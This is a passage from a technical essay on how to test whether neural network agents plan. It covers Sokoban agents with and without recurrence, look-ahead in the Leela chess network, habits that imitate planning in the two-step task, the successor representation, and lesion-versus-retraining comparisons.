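Finally, the retrained network can't keep a plan between actions, so it has to work out the whole plan again at every move, which can make its behavior inconsistent. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and even their DRC walked three steps to the right before turning back and going left. The risk is greater for a memoryless network that always makes its top-rated move, because if it ever returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same moves until time runs out.

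### Plans in the ResNet

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan in their ResNet, which has nine blocks of three convolutions each. They trained a probe to predict, for every square, which way a box would next leave it, if one ever did. They scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of its predictions that are right (precision, P) with the share of actual cases it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

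The ResNet's score was close to the DRC's.

| Network | What the probe could read at each square | Levels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 192 activations, from all layers | Hard | 86.4% |
| ResNet | 1,024 activations, from all blocks | Medium | 84.5% |
| ResNet | One layer at a time (best result) | Medium | 63.9% |
| DRC(1,1) | Its single layer | Medium | 72.3% |

The first two scores are hard to compare directly because the ResNet's probe had more than five times as many activations and the levels were easier. Still, the probe could predict 80% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, compared with at least 90% for the DRC. Moves that far ahead are hard to guess from the surroundings of a single square.

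When the researchers trained a separate probe on each layer, accuracy rose over the first four layers, which suggests that the ResNet builds its plan in stages. The best single-layer probe scored about 20 points below the combined probe, and the researchers suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. Another possibility is that the combined probe put part of the plan together itself. Training the combined probe on a ResNet with random weights would show how accurate it can be with 1,024 inputs and no learned plan.

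The DRC's plan improved from one move to the next, but the ResNet's didn't, as one would expect of a network that starts afresh at each move.

The paper's introduction calls this a "causal plan representation", but the appendix on the ResNet reports only probes. The researchers did not alter the ResNet's activations to see whether its moves changed. By their own definition, a network causally represents its plan only if it passes both tests, and the ResNet has passed just the probing test.

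In an experiment that they call preliminary, Bush and colleagues intervened on a ResNet with 24 blocks of two convolutions each and no pooling to carry information quickly across the board. They trained it for as long as their DRC. Probe accuracy peaked at about the tenth block for box movements and at about the sixteenth for the agent's own movements. They suggest that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to walk to push them there.

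They also showed the decoded plan block by block for four levels. In one, the first block's plan sent two boxes to the same target. Later blocks redirected one of them to a target farther away, leaving the nearer target for the box that could reach no other. In two of the four levels, the network had a workable plan by the tenth block. Four examples are too few to tell how often this happens, but the revision looks much like what the same researchers saw across the DRC's ticks.

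The researchers then tried to steer the ResNet onto a longer route, as they had with the DRC. They added a signal for "never" to squares on the short route and a signal for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and they had to multiply these signals by four. The edits worked very well at the first block, although the probes were less accurate there than at later blocks.

In the DRC, the same kind of edit to the box plan worked best at the last layer, with success rates of 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% for layers one to three. The difference between the networks makes sense if both plan. The DRC's last layer feeds back into its first at the next tick, so a late edit can still affect the rest of the network. In a ResNet, information only flows forward, so a late edit arrives after most of the planning is over.

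Another possible explanation for the ResNet result is that the later blocks process a strong "never" signal in the first block as a wall. The agent would then take the long route because the network represented the board incorrectly, and a network without any plan might do the same. A successful edit around the tenth block, where the box plan is most accurate, would be better evidence. The researchers found that edits to the agent's route remained effective at later blocks than edits to the box route did, which fits their account that the network plans the box's route first and the agent's second.

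### Planning with one tick per move

Networks that keep their memory but run only one tick per move also plan. Bush and colleagues found plan representations in one such network, a DRC(9,1). They also gave it five thinking steps at the start of each level. With these steps, it solved 5.3% more medium levels, compared with 0.8% more for a DRC(1,9). The plan decoded from the DRC(9,1)'s eighth layer also became more accurate over the five steps.

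Interventions on the box plan succeeded far more often at the DRC(9,1)'s sixth layer than at its eighth, even though probes were slightly more accurate at the eighth. The researchers suspect that several layers hold the plan but only the sixth can change it. An experimenter who edits only the layer with the best probe score could therefore miss a plan that the network uses.

Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1) has one layer and one tick. A probe of the network predicted box moves well in the near future and less well further ahead, and the network's plan also improved with thinking steps. Thinking steps removed about 60% of its early pacing and about 75% of DRC(3,3)'s. Removing ticks and layers seems to have shortened the network's plans but not eliminated them.

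### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-studied case of look-ahead in a network without recurrence comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one pass. They used a version that sees only the current position, so it has no memory.

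They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has one winning line, and they number its moves by counting both players' turns, so the third move is the player's second. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer works as well. They then used activation patching, running Leela on the original board while replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

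In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land was enough, on average, to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would have cut it to only about 37%. The important information moved from the third move's destination in the middle layers to the first move's destination near the end of the network.

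The researchers traced part of this movement to a single attention head, a component that passes information between squares. The head's link between those two squares is one number among about 1.5 million, but blocking it could cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

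So a feedforward network can learn to look ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. But Leela learned from moves that a search program had chosen, and a network that learns by trial and error gets no such help. The study followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead Leela looks and whether it considers alternative lines. Probes and patching found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh close to the limit. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear preference between two good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if the network compares them. However, the same attention head responded strongly to some arrangements of squares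 and hardly at all to others. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Evidence from a newer Leela network gives some support to the idea of parallel lines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into small features and found the 100 that most affected each of the two moves it rated highest. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by under 2% when the network was confident. But the features could be separate just because the network scores each move independently. Its final stage computes a move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, which encourages separation whether or not the network looks ahead. One of their case studies did find the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported.

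### A correct plan and a wrong move

A network can also look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

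Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight Leela gave to its opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead. With this change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the benefit may come from making Leela favor riskier moves on puzzles that reward them.

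In Sokoban, then, a memoryless network could represent the right route and still fail a corridor level, so we can't conclude from its failures alone that it has no plan.

### Why a ResNet may not be a non-planning control

A DRC may plan even if a ResNet plays almost as well. In Sokoban, the ResNet trained by Taufeeque and colleagues almost matched their DRC on ordinary levels, yet interventions show that the DRC's plan controls its moves.

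Using the ResNet as a baseline for activations leads to a similar mistake. The researcher might subtract the ResNet's probe score of 84.5% from the DRC's 86.4% and attribute only the remaining 1.9 points to planning. If the ResNet plans too, the subtraction removes most of what the researcher was looking for.

A large gap is also ambiguous, because the ResNet might not plan at all, or it might plan well but run out of layers on the harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues infer from its lower solve rate that it is worse at constructing correct plans. That is plausible, but the Leela results are a reason to check whether the ResNet had the right plan but didn't follow it.

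### Checking a network before using it as a control

An experimenter who wants a control network that doesn't plan should first check it for a plan, starting with a separate probe for each layer. The probes' scores would suggest a plan only if they were higher than those of probes trained on the raw picture and on an untrained network, using the same levels and a similar number of inputs. It helps to score near and distant moves separately, since almost any network could tell that a box beside a target is about to move onto it.

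The most informative levels are those where the network takes an odd or losing route. On these levels, a probe that reads the network's plan should predict that route, while a probe that has only learned what good play looks like will predict the sensible one.

Failing to find a plan is weaker evidence than finding one, because the experimenter may have probed for the wrong thing. For example, when Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a version of Pac-Man, the probe that had revealed the agent's route in Sokoban found little. Probes for where the agent would go in the next 16 steps worked much better, apparently because this agent plans only as far as its next goal.

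If the probes find what looks like a plan, the experimenter should try editing it in every layer and compare the results with those of random signals of the same strength. In a memoryless network, the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every move because the network retains nothing between moves. After editing a middle layer, the experimenter can read the plan again in later layers. If the network plans in its layers, the rest of the route should change to fit the edit, and that would be hard to explain if the edit were only pushing the network towards one move.

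The third check relies on a feedforward network having a fixed number of layers. If the network extends a path a little in each layer, it should fail once the path is too long, and thinking steps shouldn't help. The experimenter can keep a box and its target in place and rearrange the walls to lengthen the route between them. Moving the box and target apart would be a poor test, since the network might fail because information about the target hadn't reached the box.

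A network that relies on habits may also fail on long, unfamiliar routes, and the DRC itself has a limit on zigzag levels. The experimenter should therefore train networks of several depths and test whether the longest route they can solve grows with the number of layers. Probes should also show the planned path stopping partway on levels just beyond the limit.

However, we shouldn't take the number of layers as the number of moves a network can look ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill level as an input. Raising that level from 700 to 2500 on the Elo scale, a standard measure of chess strength, shifted the computation behind a move towards deeper layers, but by about the same amount for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

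This doesn't rule out a depth limit in Sokoban. Attention can link any two squares of a chessboard within one layer, so looking one move further ahead doesn't necessarily take another layer. A convolution links only nearby squares, so a convolutional network has to extend a path around walls in order, a short stretch at a time. But a layer may extend the path by several squares or do something else, so experimenters have to measure the limit rather than calculate it from the number of layers.

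## When the retrained network succeeds without planning

A network trained without recurrence or memory may also do well by learning habits that pick the same actions a planner would. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) gives the example of travelling from home to work. There are many possible routes, but an experienced commuter can just check whether it is rush hour and take the route that usually works best at that time. Someone who saw only the commuter's arrival times couldn't tell this habit from careful planning.

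### Why training finds habits

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected, regardless of how the network chose it. If a planner and a network with good habits choose the same actions, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

Planning will therefore tend to develop only if it leads to more reward than the available habits or is easier to learn. Removing recurrence makes planning harder to learn, while a habit that links one visible cue to one action may need only a layer or two. Any visible feature that predicts good actions in the training environment can serve as the cue, even if it doesn't predict them anywhere else.

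On some tasks, planning brings no extra reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance on the original version of the two-step task, the standard behavioural test for planning in humans and animals.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* to separate planning from simple habit. On each trial the participant first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b* (the common transitions), but on 30% of trials a rare transition occurs and the chosen action leads to the other state. The participant then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chance of reward for each option in the second choice drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to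 keep learning.

Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose the participant chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. A simple habit strengthens A, because A came before the reward. A planner switches to B, because *b* is now more promising and B usually leads there.

| Last trial | Simple habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
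| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

These are tendencies, since both also depend on earlier trials. Researchers measure how often a participant repeats their first-step choice after each kind of trial. If the effect of a reward on this rate depends on whether the transition was common or rare, they usually take this as evidence of planning.

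Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that keeps an estimated value V for each second-step state and rates action A as

Q(A) = P(*a* | A) V(*a*) + P(*b* | A) V(*b*),

where P(*a* | A) is the chance that A leads to *a*. It rates B in the same way. This is planning in a minimal form, because the planner predicts the consequences of each action but looks only one action ahead.

On the original task, their planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and their simple habit on 55.8%. They then built a reduced version with larger differences between good and bad choices. In this version, the agent makes only one choice per trial, and common transitions occur 80% of the time. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials in the reduced version and the simple habit on 59.4%.

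### Two habits that imitate planning

In the reduced task, a reward in *a* is evidence that *a* is currently the better state, and A is always the usual way to reach it. An agent can therefore learn a fixed response to each of the four possible endings of a trial:

- reward in *a*: choose A
- no reward in *a*: choose B
- reward in *b*: choose B
- no reward in *b*: choose A

Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue". The agent chooses its next action based on which state the last trial ended in and whether it was rewarded there, and this produces every entry in the planner's column above. For example, after A leads to *b* and a reward, the agent switches to B because it has learned to choose B whenever it sees a reward in *b*, without predicting where B will lead.

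Their second habit, "latent-state", uses more of the past. The agent estimates the probability p that *b* is currently the better state. After a reward in *b*, it updates this to

p′ = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

It then allows for a small chance that the states have just swapped. If p is above one half, it usually chooses B, and otherwise it usually chooses A. This inference is sophisticated, but it concerns what is true now, and a fixed rule turns the estimate into an action.

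Both habits work because the planner's calculation always comes down to the same comparison. With the probabilities of the reduced task,

Q(A) − Q(B) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (V(*a*) − V(*b*)).

The planner prefers A whenever it values *a* more highly than *b*. As long as the transitions never change, an agent can learn this rule and follow it without predicting where its actions lead.

The next table follows four invented trials, chosen to show how the agents differ. All the agents experience the same events, and each cell shows the action an agent would favour after that trial. The planner and the simple habit start with values of 0.5 and move them halfway towards each new outcome. The latent-state agent starts with p = 0.5 and allows for a 2% chance of a swap after each trial.

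| Events | Simple habit (value of A, value of B) | Planner (value of A, value of B) | Latent-state (p) | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A, rare transition to *b*, reward | A (0.75, 0.50) | B (0.55, 0.70) | B (79%) | B |
| 2. B, rare transition to *a*, no reward | A (0.75, 0.25) | B (0.35, 0.65) | B (92%) | B |
| 3. B, common transition to *b*, reward | A (0.75, 0.63) | B (0.38, 0.75) | B (96%) | B |
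| 4. B, common transition to *b*, no reward | A (0.75, 0.31) | B (0.29, 0.40) | B (84%) | A |

The planner and both imitators choose differently from the simple habit after the first trial. On the fourth, the reward-as-cue agent switches because of one unrewarded trial, while the planner and the latent-state agent stay with B because the earlier evidence still favours *b*.

Researchers can use this difference to detect the reward-as-cue habit by checking how trials before the last one affect the current choice. A trial's influence fades gradually for the planner and the latent-state agent, while the reward-as-cue agent's choice depends only on the last trial.

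The latent-state habit is much harder to detect. Akam and colleagues distinguished it from planning by fitting a model of each strategy to the agents' choices and comparing the fits. However, they had 100,000 simulated trials per agent, and the differences in fit were small. Real experiments have fewer trials, and a real participant may follow neither model exactly. The two strategies also earned about the same reward, so performance doesn't distinguish them.

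Even the simple habit can look like planning. In the reduced task, an agent using it showed the planner's pattern of choices, although it ignores transitions. The agent tends to choose the better action when it already values that action much more than the other, so it is likely to repeat the choice whatever happens. The better action is also more often followed by a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, the two outcomes after which a planner repeats its choice. A statistical correction for the tendency to repeat good choices removed this false sign of planning, but it doesn't distinguish the other two habits from planning.

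### What a feedforward network could learn from one trial

If a feedforward network is trained on the reduced task and its only input is how the last trial ended, it needs to learn just the four responses of the reward-as-cue habit. The last trial points to the better state 80% of the time, so the network chooses the better action on 80% of trials. It then reaches the better state on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials and earns a reward on 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 60.8%. The first trial after each swap, when the cue is out of date, lowers the reward rate to about 60.4%. Adding the network's last action to its input would not help.

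If the network sees the last three trials, it can go with the majority of the evidence. The same kind of calculation gives about 63.1%.

| Strategy | Trials rewarded |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 50% |
| Simple habit, with values carried over from trial to trial | 59.4% (simulated) |
| Feedforward habit, last trial only | 60.4% (calculated) |
| Feedforward habit, last three trials | 63.1% (calculated) |
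| Planner, with values carried over | 64.9% (simulated) |
| Always choosing the better action | 68% (calculated) |

If the full network performs as well as the simulated planner, the retrained feedforward network scores 4.5 points lower with one trial of history and 1.8 points lower with three. Such a small drop would not show that the feedforward network had learned to plan in its layers, because the last-trial habit needs no prediction and still does slightly better than a simple habit that has memory.

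A planner that knew only how the last trial ended would rate *b* above *a* after a reward in *b*, and would choose B. It would make the same choice as the habit in all four cases, so the score couldn't distinguish the two.

### A recurrent network that looked like a planner

The same doubt applies to networks with memory. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network of 48 LSTM units on a version of the two-step task. The probability of a common transition stayed at 80%. One second-step state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes, so it could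 adapt only through the state it carried from step to step.

Eight networks trained this way all showed the stay-or-switch pattern of a planner. The researchers also examined one network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and what it then experienced. These closely matched the errors of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89). They had no measurable relation to the errors of a simple habit algorithm once the researchers had removed what the two algorithms had in common. The researchers call the network's behaviour model-based, the usual term for planning with a predictive model. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the experiment, uses the more cautious phrase "behavior emulating a model-based strategy".

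The caution was justified. In the 2018 study, trials further back also influenced the network's choices. This is evidence against a habit based on the last trial alone, but not against the latent-state habit. The match in prediction errors isn't evidence against the latent-state habit either, because the planning algorithm that the researchers used for comparison itself kept track of which state was currently better. A network that inferred the hidden state without planning could be expected to make similar errors.

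Later work suggests that the networks learn the latent-state habit. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several models to the networks' choices. Planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state model.

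*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reaches the same conclusion by another method. For every trial, the researchers plotted how strongly the network preferred one action against how much that preference then changed. Different strategies produce different curves. An agent that learns from prediction errors changes its preference a lot after a surprising reward, while an agent that infers a hidden state changes its preference little if it was already confident. The trained network's curves resembled those of an agent that infers a hidden state, not those of a planner. The match wasn't perfect, because the same preference could be followed by slightly different changes depending on earlier events.

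This result is less surprising given the amount of training. The link between where rewards occur and which action is better becomes apparent only after the states have swapped several times, and the network of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had a million trials to find it. Akam and colleagues think habits that imitate planning are unlikely in most human studies, because people do only about 200 trials and know how the task works.

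A feedforward network could also do well on their version of the task. The previous trial is a better cue there, and a network that saw only that trial's outcome would earn a reward on about 68% of trials, compared with 74% for an agent that always knew the better state. A network retrained without recurrence would therefore score at most about 6 percentage points below the recurrent one, and quite possibly neither would be planning.

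### Storing where actions lead

An agent can also substitute the successor representation for planning. The agent stores a summary of where it usually ends up from each state, and combines this with the current rewards to choose an action. This gives it some of the flexibility of planning without having to work through any sequence of actions.

Let T be a table in which the entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that the agent, behaving as it normally does, goes from s to s′ in one step. Let r list the reward in each state, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reward Bases* derives the successor representation from the usual definition of a state's value. The value is the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, and so on:

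V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r.

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum in brackets is the successor matrix M, and it equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so

M = (I − γT)⁻¹ and V = Mr.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent starting in s, with later visits discounted. The agent can learn M gradually from experience, without calculating the inverse.

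An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to the left room and the right door to the right room, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, M is as follows.

| Starting from | Left door | Left room | Right door | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Left room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the left room contains 10 points and the right room contains 1, the left door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent goes left.

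Now the experimenter swaps the rewards and shows the agent the new contents of each room, without letting it go through the doors again. The agent puts the new rewards into V = Mr. The left door is now worth 0.9 and the right door 9, so the agent chooses the right door on its next attempt, as a planner would.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay where they are but the experimenter swaps the passages, so that the left door leads to the right room and the right door to the left room. A planner that knows about the swap goes right. The successor agent still has the old M, so it values the left door at 9 and goes left.

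The agent also recovers slowly. Suppose that on each trip it moves the left door's row of M halfway towards what it has just experienced. The left door's value falls from 9 to 4.95, then to 2.93 and 1.91, and approaches 0.9. But the agent also values the right door at 0.9, because it hasn't been through that door since the swap. The left door's value never falls below 0.9, so the agent keeps choosing that door indefinitely unless it sometimes tries the other one at random.

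The successor representation can also fail when rewards change, because M describes the agent's old behaviour. If the agent has always turned left at a later junction, M records no visits to the room on the right, so a large new reward there adds nothing to the value of the starting point, even if the agent knows about it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have shown similar difficulties in experiments when transitions or the best behaviour change.

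A feedforward network could easily learn this substitute if the layout never changed. It could store M in its weights and multiply it by the visible rewards in a single layer. But in Sokoban the walls differ between levels and the boxes move, so a single stored M would be of little use. The network would have to recompute much of M for each board, which is a large part of what a planner does.

### Using the environment as memory

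An agent without memory can also leave information in the world and read it back later. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, where the sign is no longer visible. If the corridor is two squares wide, a memoryless agent can learn to walk on the left side when the sign points left and on the right side when it points right. At the far end, it can tell which way to turn from the side it is on. Staying close to walls may have helped the blind navigation agents partly for similar reasons.

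*Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a deliberate version of this idea. The researchers gave a memoryless agent a few external memory bits, which it could see as part of its observation and change with special actions. The agent had to learn when to set a bit and how to respond to it later.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied agents with no recurrence and no such special actions. They call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. One example is a folded page corner, which shows a reader where they stopped. They prove that when a history contains an artifact, one observation can be removed from the history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

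In their experiments, agents looked for a goal on a 13×13 grid. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it, each marked with a faint pattern of noise. The shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground in one condition and absent in the other. The simplest agents multiplied each pixel by a learned weight. An agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward with the path visible than an agent with 64 did without it. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent moved around, which is closer to leaving a trail of breadcrumbs. The researchers conclude that agents can learn to use a trail as memory without training aimed at doing so.

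The experiment with the shortest path is weak evidence of memory because the researchers drew the path themselves, so an agent can follow it without learning anything about its own past. They also measured memory by the number of learned weights, not the amount of carried state. Their results show that marks in the environment can make a task easier for a small memoryless network, but not how much carried state such marks can replace.

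An agent can also store information in its position in a Sokoban level. Without memory, it can still keep working on the same box from one move to the next by pushing whichever box it is standing behind. The experimenter can test for this by moving the agent to another square partway through a level. If it then switches to a different box for no good reason, its position was probably what kept it working on the first one. In the corridor example, an agent that relied on its position would turn the wrong way after being moved to the other side, whereas an agent that remembered the sign internally would still turn correctly.

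A network that stores information in its surroundings has a substitute for memory, but not necessarily for planning. An agent could plan a route at the start and then use its position to stay on it. The stored information explains how the network manages without state carried between steps, but the experimenter still has to find out how the network selects what to store.

### Tests that expose each substitute

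A substitute for planning depends on something that stayed the same throughout training, so the experimenter should change it and watch the agent's first choices, before the agent has time to learn. The revaluation experiments described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* are a good example of such a test. People first learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally they chose between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the change, so they couldn't have learned the right answer by trying it.

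The table gives the result to expect if the agent has information about the change but no practice with it.

| Test | Planner | Reward-as-cue or latent-state habit | Successor representation | Marks in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rewards | Changes its first choice at once | Adapts to the kind of swap it trained on, but not to new kinds of change | Adapts at once if its old behaviour led to the places affected | Follows the old marks |
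| Changed transitions | Changes its first choice at once | Chooses the action that used to be right | Keeps its old choice until it has relearned M | Follows the old marks, even if they now lead elsewhere |
| Blocked route | Takes another route from the start | Repeats the usual action | Heads for the block and adapts slowly | Follows the marks to the block |
| Larger problem | Copes until it runs out of layers or time | Fails when it meets situations for which it has no response | Has no entries for new states | May cope, if following the marks is enough |

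Changing the rewards is the least informative test for the two-step task, because the habits already cope with swapped rewards. Changing the transitions is much more informative. If A starts leading mostly to *b*, the last-trial habit picks the wrong action about 80% of the time in the reduced task and earns a reward on roughly 39% of trials, which is worse than choosing at random.

Akam and colleagues suggested building such reversals into the task, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version that does so. A reward in *a* then no longer shows which action to choose next, so the original habits stop working. A network could still learn a more complicated habit by inferring which state is better and which transitions are in force, then memorizing the right action for each of the four combinations. This is a serious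 concern when a network trains for a million trials. An experimenter can check for it by leaving one combination out of training and testing the network on it, because a planner can work out the right action from what it knows about rewards and transitions, while a network that only memorized actions has none stored for that combination.

A planner can fail these tests too. If its knowledge of where actions lead is fixed in its weights, it will plan from wrong predictions when the transitions change. The experimenter should therefore change things the network can see, or that it had to keep track of during training. In Sokoban, this means moving a target to change the rewards and adding a wall to change the transitions, while keeping the rules for pushing boxes the same.

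Testing the agent on a larger map is more useful alongside a test with a blocked route. An agent that follows a trail should do well on the larger map and badly when something blocks the trail, while a planner with too few layers should show the opposite pattern.

### What a substitute means for the original network

If the retrained network relies on a habit, planning isn't necessary to reach that score on the task, but the original network may still plan. For example, suppose a network retrained on the reduced two-step task uses the last-trial habit. The difference in reward between it and the original would be about the same whether the original plans or uses the latent-state habit, because those two strategies earn about the same reward.

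A memory lesion wouldn't distinguish a planner from a network with the latent-state habit either. If the experimenter cleanly resets the original network's memory before every trial and then shows it how the last trial ended, either kind of network can use only that one result. Both would then choose B after a reward in *b* and A after no reward there, and would fall to about 60.4%. Reversing the transitions could tell them apart, provided the original network had learned to track transitions during training.

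## Running both experiments on the same question

Researchers have run both experiments, or similar ones, on networks that label DNA sequences, on a model that solves grid puzzles, and on language models. Only the language-model studies are about planning. The DNA networks have no recurrence, and the puzzle model fills in a whole answer without choosing a series of actions. The DNA and puzzle studies are still useful here because performance dropped by very different amounts in the two experiments, and the researchers collected enough other evidence to look for the reason.

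### A lesion that removed two things at once

Tian's networks read 4,096 positions along a chromosome and classify each one as coming from one of two populations. A single position is weak evidence, so it helps to use many. The network is a stack of nine convolutional blocks. After the first block, each output depends on nine positions. Each later block widens that range, which reaches 2,049 positions for the whole stack. The experiment tests how much the eight later blocks contribute to the network's accuracy.

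Each block adds its output to its input, so removing one passes the input through unchanged, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a replacement value. Tian removed the eight blocks from trained networks, and separately trained networks that had only the first block. On simulated chromosomes at five levels of difficulty, removing the blocks after training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3511 (about 35 percentage points), 8.3 times the average drop of 0.0423 from training with only the first block. On real human chromosomes the drops were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1.

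It seems odd that a network with a view of nine positions can do almost as well as one with a view of 2,049. The explanation is normalization, a routine step that rescales a layer's activations to keep them in a convenient range:

zₜ = γ(xₜ − μ) ÷ σ + β

Here xₜ is the activation at position t, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. If the network calculates μ and σ over the whole sequence, every position receives some information about every other. A single distant position affects a given position only about 0.003% as much as that position affects itself, so an experimenter who changed one position at a time would probably dismiss the effect. But the mean combines thousands of distant positions. About three-quarters of the sequences come entirely from one population, so the network needs little more than a rough average over the sequence.

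The blocks that widen the view also contain normalization layers, so the lesion removes normalization along with the wider view. The remaining block still calculates an average over the sequence, but its weights were trained to work with the later blocks and can't turn that average into good labels without them. A network trained with only one block learns to produce good labels from the average.

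Tian tested this explanation by changing only what the normalization layers average over. The table gives results at one level of difficulty, where guessing would score 50%. The lesioned scores are calculated from the published accuracies and the published drops in accuracy after lesioning.

| Normalization averages over | Full network | After the lesion | Trained without the blocks | Lesion cost ÷ retraining cost |
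|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 96.1% | 55.1% | 91.6% | 9.1 |
| One position at a time | 95.1% | 51.4% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Across five kinds of normalization, the ratio was 9.1 or 9.8 when the network averaged over the sequence at test time and 1.1 to 1.3 when it didn't. One of the networks with a low ratio had averaged over the sequence during training but used fixed constants at test time, so the ratio depends on whether the average is available when the network answers.

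Lesioning causes much the same drop in performance in both rows, because both lesioned networks are close to guessing. The ratio changes because the drop after retraining changes. Tian concludes that the lesion overstates what the blocks contribute. That is right if the question is what the task requires, but the large drop after lesioning accurately describes the trained network, which couldn't work without those blocks. The control explains why the two drops differ, but it doesn't show how much of the lesioned network's collapse came from losing the averages and how much from losing the wider view.

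The measured effect of task difficulty also depended on the experiment. In a milder version, Tian removed only the blocks with the widest reach and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. As the task became harder, the remaining share fell from 79% to 28% after a lesion, but only from 97% to 90% after retraining. Someone with only the lesion results would have concluded that hard problems rely on distant information far more than easy ones. A researcher who lesions a Sokoban network's memory and finds that hard levels suffer most could make the same mistake.

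How well the substitute works also depends on the data. When the population changed about three times per sequence instead of 0.3 times, an average over the whole sequence was less informative, and the retraining penalty rose from 0.045 to 0.175.

A DRC's pooled summaries of the board are similar to the hidden averages, and a reset wipes them along with the rest of the carried state. Tian recommends training another network without the suspected extra route, which in a DRC is the pooled summaries, and repeating the lesion. If the lesion lowers this network's performance much less, part of the original drop came from losing a quick way to send information across the board.

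### Loops that matter more in training than at test time

Sapient, a Singapore-based laboratory, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly refining its answer. In each loop it produces a complete answer, then passes its internal state through the same weights again. This recurrence happens within a single decision, like a DRC's ticks, although each HRM loop contains several passes through its layers.

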